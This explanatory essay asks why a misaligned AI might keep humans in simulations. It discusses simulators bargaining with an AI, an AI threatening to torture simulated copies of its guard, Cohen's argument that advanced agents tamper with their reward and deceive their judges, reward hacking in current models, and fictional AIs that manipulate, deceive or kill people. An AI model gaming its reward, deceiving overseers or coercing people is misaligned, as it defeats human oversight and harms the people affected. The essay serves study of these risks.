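In Matolcsi's plan, a future civilisation with a friendly superintelligence runs many simulations of societies that are about to build AI. When an AI takes over one of these societies, the simulators watch what it does. It passes if it prevents other dangerous AIs, changes its own code so that it can never harm humans, and leaves them free on Earth for at least a billion years. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it fails, it gets at most a server to run on.

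An AI that took over the real Earth would not know whether it was in one of these simulations. Suppose it puts the probability at q. By sparing people, it gains ten planets if it is in a simulation and gives up one if it isn't. It comes out ahead if:

10q > 1 − q

That is true when q is more than 1/11, or about 9%. The simulators could lower this threshold by offering more planets. They might have to, because the AI could lose much more than a planet if sparing people delayed its expansion. Matolcsi calculates that a year's delay would deprive it of at most a hundred-millionth of the resources it could reach, and he thinks enough people would promise ten times that share to save their families.

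He would also offer the AI something for less generous treatment. If it killed everyone physically but ran emulations of them in a virtual world, he would give it two planets, as long as he was assured that the emulations were conscious.

Given those rewards, an AI that doubted it was in a simulation would choose the virtual world. If running the emulations takes almost no resources, they are worth 2q planets to the AI. Leaving the Earth alone is worth 10q − (1 − q) planets, which is more only if q is above 1/9, or about 11%. If q is 1%, the AI would lose by sparing the planet but gain by emulating everyone, as long as the emulations took less than a fiftieth of a planet's resources.

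Matolcsi's offer is a rare case in which an AI with no interest in humans would have a reason to run them in a simulated world. The offer is for running emulations, so a stored scan wouldn't earn the two planets. But the offer gives the AI no reason to deceive anyone, so the emulated people could know where they were and why.

Soares has objected to several plans of this kind because he thinks an AI would recognise the real world, which contains far more computing power than any simulation humans could build. For example, humans would find it very hard to fake the global stock market's response to a superintelligent trader. This objection is convincing against simulations built by people today, but Matolcsi's simulators would have the resources of many galaxies. They would also only have to fool a young AI, which would fail the test if it put effort into finding out whether it was in a simulation.

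Soares also asks why a simulator would reward kindness to humans in particular. It might equally reward an AI for pursuing its own goals well, or for filling the universe with tiny corkscrews or giant gold obelisks. Simulators have limited resources, and ensuring human survival is only one of many ways to use them.

Matolcsi answers that anyone who recreated Earth just before an AI takeover would probably have some connection with Earth. They might be descendants of humans or of an AI that defeated them, and he thinks the humans' descendants would have at least as good a reason to run the simulation as the AI's.

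Matolcsi's answer deals fairly well with the obelisk objection. A simulator who wants obelisks has no particular reason to want people dead, so the AI could leave one planet alone and build them elsewhere. Only a simulator who punished mercy would cancel out one who rewarded it. But the AI would still have to believe that simulators who care about humans are common enough to matter. Matolcsi admits that it might become too unsure of what the simulators wanted, or refuse to give up a real planet for an imaginary reward. It might also kill a large part of humanity during the takeover, when speed mattered more to it than ten planets.

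The plan would create something like the Matrix, with an AI as the main victim of the deception. Matolcsi would like the humans in it to have no conscious experience, or to be volunteers playing a part. If neither were possible, he would give them an afterlife good enough to make them glad they had existed.

### Simulated hostages

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong published a thought experiment in 2010 about an AI locked inside a computer. After failing to persuade its guard, Dave, to release it, the AI threatens to create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It says that every copy will start where Dave was five minutes ago and live through the same conversation, and that it will torture only the copies that refuse to release it. Then it asks Dave how certain he is that he's outside the computer.

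If there are a million copies of Dave and he can't tell whether he is one of them, his chance of being the original is one in 1,000,001. He may think that refusing would almost certainly lead to torture.

However, the AI can frighten Dave without running any copies, as long as he believes that it can run them. Simulating five minutes for a million people adds up to about nine and a half years of experience, while the torture would add up to a billion years and need about 100 million times as much computing. The AI has no further use for the copies if Dave gives in, and torturing them won't open the box if he refuses.

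Dave can also check whether the threat is realistic by looking at the electricity meter. Even at 70 watts per person, a figure based on Bostrom's lowest estimate, a million emulations running at normal speed would draw 70 megawatts.

Carrying out a threat benefits the threatener only if it influences somebody's later decisions. A kidnapper who kills a hostage may get a ransom sooner from the next family because they know about the killing. An AI in a sealed box lacks this incentive because nobody outside can see what happens to the copies. An AI that expected to deal with others for millions of years might have more reason to follow through, especially if they could read its code and see whether it was bluffing.

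Suppose the victim gives in with probability p, that giving in is worth G to the AI, and that following through would cost it C. If the AI always follows through when the victim refuses, making threats pays when:

pG > (1 − p)C

If the victim would never give in, p is zero, and the AI can only lose by making the threat. An AI that can copy Dave's brain can also find out how he would respond. If the copies switch the machine off as soon as they hear the threat, the AI has a strong reason not to threaten Dave.

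The AI could instead simulate people similar to Dave who would give in. These people might suffer, but the threat to Dave would be much weaker, because if he knows he is the kind of person who refuses, he can be fairly confident that he isn't one of them.

A policy of refusing to give in to threats has to hold even when the threat is frightening. Soares argues that an agent shouldn't make an exception for an opponent who seems mad enough to carry out a threat for no benefit, because others would then have a reason to make themselves equally mad. An AI could presumably stick to the policy more easily than a human guard could.

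It can also be hard to tell a threat from an offer. An AI that charges aliens for scans it would otherwise delete to save space is making a harsh offer. Creating new people in order to hurt them is a threat, because the AI would have no reason to create them if nobody were willing to pay. A policy of refusing threats but accepting fair offers would remove the AI's motive for creating these people, but not its motive for offering the scans.

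After a takeover, with no guard left to threaten, the AI's obvious target would be a friendly AI or an alien civilisation that cared about human minds. The target couldn't use the same threat in return, because an AI such as a paperclip maximiser wouldn't care what happened to the copies.

In *The Matrix Reloaded*, the Architect makes a threat of this kind when he tells Neo that unless he cooperates, the system will crash and kill everyone connected to it. The hostages are real people, and Neo cares about them. But he refuses, and the machines keep the Matrix running.

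### Which deals need running minds

The deals differ mainly in whether the other party bargains for people's survival, for the life they live in the meantime, or for relief from a threat.

| Deal | What the AI has to keep | When it has to run minds in a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Buying work or cooperation from humans | Living people in the real world | Never |
| Selling humans to aliens | Stored scans | Briefly, if buyers want to inspect a sample |
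| Trading with distant humans | Whatever those humans are predicted to want | If they value virtual lives and would pay too little for real ones |
| Insuring against being in a simulation | The Earth, or emulations for a smaller reward | If it thinks a simulation is possible but unlikely |
| Threatening someone who cares about humans | A scan, or just a convincing claim to have one | If following through would make later threats work |

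A buyer might want to speak to one of the scanned people before paying for all eight billion scans, just as hostage negotiators often ask for proof of life. The AI could allow this by running one scan for an hour in a simulated room, without simulating a city.

Trade would support the full Matrix scenario if the buyer paid for every year of ordinary human life and wanted the people to know nothing about the arrangement. An alien collector who valued undisturbed human history might do that, but only if he preferred a simulation to a real planet. The AI would also need some reason to expect such a buyer before meeting one. Until it received an offer, it could keep everyone in storage instead of running the simulation.

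## Goals that refer to humans: approval, happiness and care

A buyer could make humans valuable to an AI that has no interest in them. But an AI might value humans itself if its goal refers to their approval, happiness or survival. Efficiency doesn't automatically rule humans out in these cases, because an AI whose goal is happy people can't achieve it by replacing them with solar panels.

The strength of the motive depends on whether humans are part of the AI's final goal or only a means to it. If they are only a means, the AI will stop using them when it finds an easier way to reach the goal.

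### Approval and the shortcut past the judge

Companies train AI systems partly by reinforcement learning, which scores a program's behaviour with a number called the reward and makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward often depends on people's opinions of the program's work. An AI that wanted reward could therefore gain by controlling what its judges see and hear, and a Matrix would give it complete control over that.

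*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would have a reason to interfere with its own reward. Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 showing how good the world is, and a camera that reads the number and sends it to the AI as its reward.

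The designers want the AI to conclude that improving the world brings reward. But everything the AI has seen fits equally well with the explanation that the reward is whatever number the camera records. The AI could test which explanation is right by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward would match the paper, so the AI would have a reason to write a 1 on it and stop anyone from taking it away.

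The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The AI is at least as good as people at thinking of possible explanations for its reward.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the answer is worth more than the test costs.
3. It doesn't begin with a strong bias towards the explanation its designers want.
4. A test that would settle the matter is cheap.
5. It is possible for an AI to gain lasting control of its reward.
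6. A sufficiently advanced AI could defeat the people who tried to stop it.

In the University of Oxford article *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen defends the first assumption by saying that if people can think of such explanations, a very advanced agent can too. He accepts that other assumptions can fail. A chess program would probably never model its reward as coming from anything but winning, because the alternative explanation involves a planet, a computer and people who run it. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the second assumption, though he expects ordinary progress to produce agents that satisfy it.

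One of the podcast's hosts suggested showing the AI some false numbers during training and telling it that they didn't count. Cohen replied that if the designers marked these cases by pressing a button, the AI could conclude that its reward was whatever the camera saw while nobody was pressing the button.

Cohen concludes in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* that an AI meeting all six assumptions would kill everyone. Even with the highest possible reward, it could still make that reward more secure. It might build defences against comets, for example, to raise its chance of keeping control from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. People would compete with it for energy and might try to switch it off.

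Since the magic box doesn't exist, a person would have to judge the world and type in the number. The AI could then attribute its reward to the state of the world, the person's beliefs about the world, the keys she presses or the number that reaches the computer. It could forge news reports to test whether her beliefs mattered more than the facts. But an AI that could run a convincing simulated world for her could certainly have a robot press the keys, which would show that her beliefs didn't matter either.

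An AI that wants only reward has a reason to deceive its judges only while it can't bypass them. That is most likely before a takeover, when the judges are still doing their jobs. Forged reports and doctored videos would be enough to deceive them, and the AI could ignore everyone else.

### Whether training makes an AI want reward

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that training an AI with reward need not make it want reward. In his view, reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot was paying attention to the rubbish, so the training strengthens its tendency to look for rubbish and pick it up. Like a person avoiding addictive drugs, a robot that later learns about the button has a reason not to press it, because doing so would train the robot to care about buttons instead of bins.

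Turner also rejects the argument that because training selects for high reward, it must produce reward-seekers. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but most people want food, company and children rather than as many copies of their genes as possible.

The two arguments are partly about different kinds of AI system. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised agent that plans to get as much reward as it can. Turner was writing about common training methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly, without requiring it to predict reward and plan for it. He agrees that an agent designed to maximise reward would seize control of its reward, but doubts that real training produces such an agent.

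Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect standard training alone to produce it. He had assumed that a system would form its values before it knew what reward was. But language models read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so the training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

Work from 2025 and 2026 found that AI models often pursue the measure of success instead of the task, such as by writing code that passes tests without solving the problem. This doesn't settle the dispute, because a model may do this without caring about the reward itself. Models seem to tamper with the reward directly much less often. In a 2024 experiment at Anthropic, a model changed its own reward function in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. Researchers can't reliably tell which motive is behind a particular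 action.

If Turner is right, an AI may come to want something that usually accompanied reward during training, and human approval is an obvious candidate. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's final goals with their instrumental ones. For example, people might reward an AI for satisfying its users because satisfied users have usually been well served. The AI might then learn to value users' satisfaction as an end in itself.

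Approval would then be a final goal, and a forged number would no longer satisfy it. This is a better motive for keeping people than reward, since the AI would need somebody to approve of it, though perhaps not anyone alive today.

### Happiness taken literally

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls it perverse instantiation when an AI meets its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. If the goal is to make people smile, the AI could paralyse their faces into permanent smiles. If the programmers forbid it to touch the facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them.

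Telling the AI to make people happy instead doesn't solve the problem, because it could put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Bostrom suggests that it would be more efficient for the AI to upload people, give their minds the digital equivalent of a drug, record a minute of ecstasy and replay it forever on fast computers.

The AI might understand that its programmers did not want this. But as Bostrom points out, its final goal would be to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

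Simulated bliss of this kind doesn't require a convincing world like the Matrix. A person with an electrode in her pleasure centre doesn't need a realistic street to walk down, and a person who repeats the same minute needs only the part of the street she can reach in that time. When people in the film rejected a perfect world, the machines built a worse one, whereas an AI that wanted only pleasure would have changed the people instead.

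A happiness goal leads to a simulated world only if the AI also has to leave people's minds largely as they are. Most people can't be happy for long without friends, interests and something to do, so an AI under that constraint would have to supply those things or convincing imitations. In a simulation, it could give everyone an enormous house or an adoring audience without having to provide real ones.

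### Friendship and ponies

*Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), a My Little Pony fan fiction by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, is a detailed example. A games studio creates an AI called Princess Celestia to run an online game set in Equestria. Her goal is to satisfy human values through friendship and ponies.

Celestia can satisfy people's values much better in a world she controls than on Earth, so she develops a way to upload their brains and invites everyone to emigrate to Equestria as ponies. Her programmers have forbidden her to upload people or alter their minds without their consent, but she can persuade them, and she knows what each person finds hardest to refuse. As more people leave, life on Earth gets worse and the offer becomes more attractive.

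The new ponies live in worlds that suit them, with companions Celestia designed to be good friends. Most are very happy. Meanwhile, she takes the Earth apart to build more computers and spreads into space, where she does the same to living things that don't fit her definition of human.

This scenario passes all four tests of a motive for a Matrix. Celestia's goal is to satisfy human values, so nothing else can replace humans. A stored scan has no experiences, so storing people wouldn't satisfy their values. She can also provide ponies and perfect friends with far fewer resources in software than on a farm. The main difference from the film is that the people of Equestria know they live in a simulation.

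The scenario works because the programmers gave Celestia an unusually convenient goal. They defined human values well enough for her to satisfy them, and limited the result to ponies. They also added a rule about consent. Without that rule, she could have changed people's values to make them easier to satisfy.

Nobody knows how to give an AI such a goal. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen says there is no clear way to turn a sentence like "make the world better" into a program that chooses actions to achieve it. Language models now follow many written instructions well, but this doesn't show that any instruction has become a model's final goal. An AI that learned its goal from millions of examples might end up with one much messier than a goal stated in a sentence.

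### An AI that cares a little

An AI might also care about people slightly, the way someone might care about the birds in her garden without wanting to spend much on them. If it wanted people to survive and enjoy their lives while using as little energy as possible, it might run them in a simulation.

Uploading people may save too little to matter. Greenblatt guesses that once the AIs had secured their power, keeping people in their bodies would take between one and a thousand times the resources of emulating them. Even the high end would be a tiny part of what an AI could control, so he doesn't think many of the likely outcomes involve uploading people against their will. A reader of his notes thinks he should compare keeping people in their bodies with everything else the AI could do with the matter. The reader assumes that a person needs supplies and surroundings of a hundred times their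 own weight, and estimates that a computer made from all that could do in one second what today's computers would do in 3 billion years.

Another reader replied that if this argument works, it should also apply to people's own values, and people should want a universe without biological humans. Most people would find that conclusion strange, so an AI with partly human values might not reach it either.

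Whether an AI would have such values is uncertain. Christiano thinks a mind's preferences form messily and are rarely simple, so an AI could easily end up caring a little about the civilisation that made it. He could accept a 50% chance of this, but thinks 10% is too low. Language models also learn from human writing, much of which is about people who care about one another. Greenblatt thinks the training that companies do for commercial reasons might be enough to give an AI a small preference for respecting what existing minds want.

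The evidence from human writing is weaker than it looks, because a model that learns to write like a kind person also learns to write like a cruel one, and it can do both well without any feeling for the people involved. Critics of Greenblatt add that human kindness developed under particular conditions that AI training doesn't reproduce. One of them argues that if training gave an AI real respect for people by default, the problem of making AI safe would be nearly solved, because developers would only have to strengthen that respect.

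That last argument is too strong. Greenblatt is talking about an AI that would give up perhaps a billionth of its resources for people, and developers might not know how to turn this into an AI they could trust with the rest. But his argument also requires the small preference to be one that favors people. An AI could instead have a slight wish to preserve the Earth's ecosystem or make the planet beautiful, and might see humans as the main obstacle. Greenblatt answers that the AI could do something else with the Earth and still keep people alive elsewhere using few resources.

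Someone who really cares about others may still interfere with them. One reader imagines a planet of conscious beings whose deepest wish is to build a machine that will turn them and their children into paperclips. Many humans who discovered this planet would want to stop them and perhaps raise the children to want something else. An AI that learned to care from human examples might want to intervene in our lives for similar reasons.

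The Matrix scenario requires an AI that cares only about people's comfort and not their wishes, so that it can put them in a simulation without asking. An AI that respected their wishes would have to ask first, and many would refuse.

### Better humans than the ones we have

A goal that refers to humans may not protect the humans alive now. Just as farmers bred hens that lay faster, an AI could breed or design people who satisfied its goal better. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* points out that even farmers on fairly friendly terms with their cattle decide which ones breed.

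For example, an AI might want as much human happiness as possible. If it has P watts to spend, and each mind uses c watts and has happiness h, the total is:

(P / c) × h

The AI should therefore fill its computers with whatever kind of mind has the highest h/c, as long as that mind counts as human. The people now alive are unlikely to have the highest h/c, because they worry, get bored and use much of their brains for things that have nothing to do with happiness.

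The people alive today would also be a tiny minority of the minds an AI could run. At 70 watts per emulation, a figure based on Bostrom's lowest estimate, the Sun's whole output could run about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> minds. Today's eight billion people would be about one in 700 trillion of those. An AI might include these people for sentimental reasons, but leaving them out would hardly change the total.

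The ending of AI 2027, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, applies the same idea to approval. In it, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in 2030, and robots scan the brains of the dead "for future study or revival". By 2035 the AI has covered the Earth with laboratories and data centres. Engineered creatures, which are to humans "what corgis are to wolves", sit in office-like rooms, watch displays of what is happening and enthusiastically approve of it.

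Consensus-1 inherited the goals of Agent-4, an earlier AI that a company had trained to do research. A note to AI 2027 describes those goals as a "complicated kludgy mess" that roughly meant doing impressive research, gaining knowledge and resources, and increasing the AI's power. The creatures exist because their approval satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. Such a drive could plausibly come from training in which people in offices looked at results and approved of them.

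An AI would not need to keep these creatures in a simulated world. It has to deceive its judges only if they would disapprove of the truth, and the creatures approve of everything. Once an AI can breed or build them, simulating an Earth full of sceptical humans would be a wasteful way to get praise.

The brain scans fit the motives for keeping information about humans or the option of bringing them back. Another note suggests that, because of the scans, "arguably" only a few people really died. But nobody in the story has revived anyone by 2035, so the dead aren't living in a simulation.

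AI 2027 shows that an AI can want something recognisably human, keep a record of every brain it can scan, and still have no reason to simulate any of them. Its authors chose the ending, so it is not evidence that a real AI would behave this way.

### Goals that need the people now alive

An AI has a reason to keep the present population only if its goal refers to those particular people. A museum that wants the original *Mona Lisa* won't accept a copy, even one in better condition. Similarly, an AI might be loyal to the people who made it, or want to satisfy the preferences of everyone alive on a certain date. The table compares such goals with ones that other minds could satisfy as well or better.

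| Final goal | What would satisfy it best | Needs the people now alive? | Needs a simulated world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval from human-like minds | Creatures designed to approve | No | No, since they would approve of the truth |
| As much human happiness as possible | A huge number of minds designed for pleasure | No | No |
| The survival of the human species | A small, well-protected colony | Only to found the colony | No |
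| That the people now alive get what they want | Freedom, help and resources | Yes | Only for those who choose it |
| That the people now alive believe they have what they want | A convincing world that suits each of them | Yes | Yes, if the AI can't simply change their beliefs |

The last two goals sound alike but would lead to very different treatment. Suppose a woman wants her daughter to be happy. An AI that wanted her to have what she wants would have to look after the daughter, but one that cared only about what the mother believed could show her a happy, simulated daughter instead.

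Many people would object to living in a simulation, though perhaps fewer than one might expect. In a study published in 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that their lives so far had been a simulation. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. When he told them they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay. An AI that wanted to give people what they want might therefore keep some of them in a simulation with their consent, especially if it had already ruined the world outside.

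An AI that cared only about people's beliefs would have to keep the simulation secret. A mother who believed that her daughter was happy, for example, would stop believing it if she found out about the simulation. The AI would need to keep her conscious and, if it had a rule against altering her mind, keep the world convincing.

An AI could acquire such a goal by accident. A company might train a personal assistant on its customers' reports of how satisfied they were, and the assistant might learn to value the satisfaction of those particular customers. But to end up keeping them in a simulation, it would also have to learn not to satisfy them by altering their minds, without learning that it shouldn't deceive them. Developers who worried about an assistant altering minds would probably have worried about deception too.
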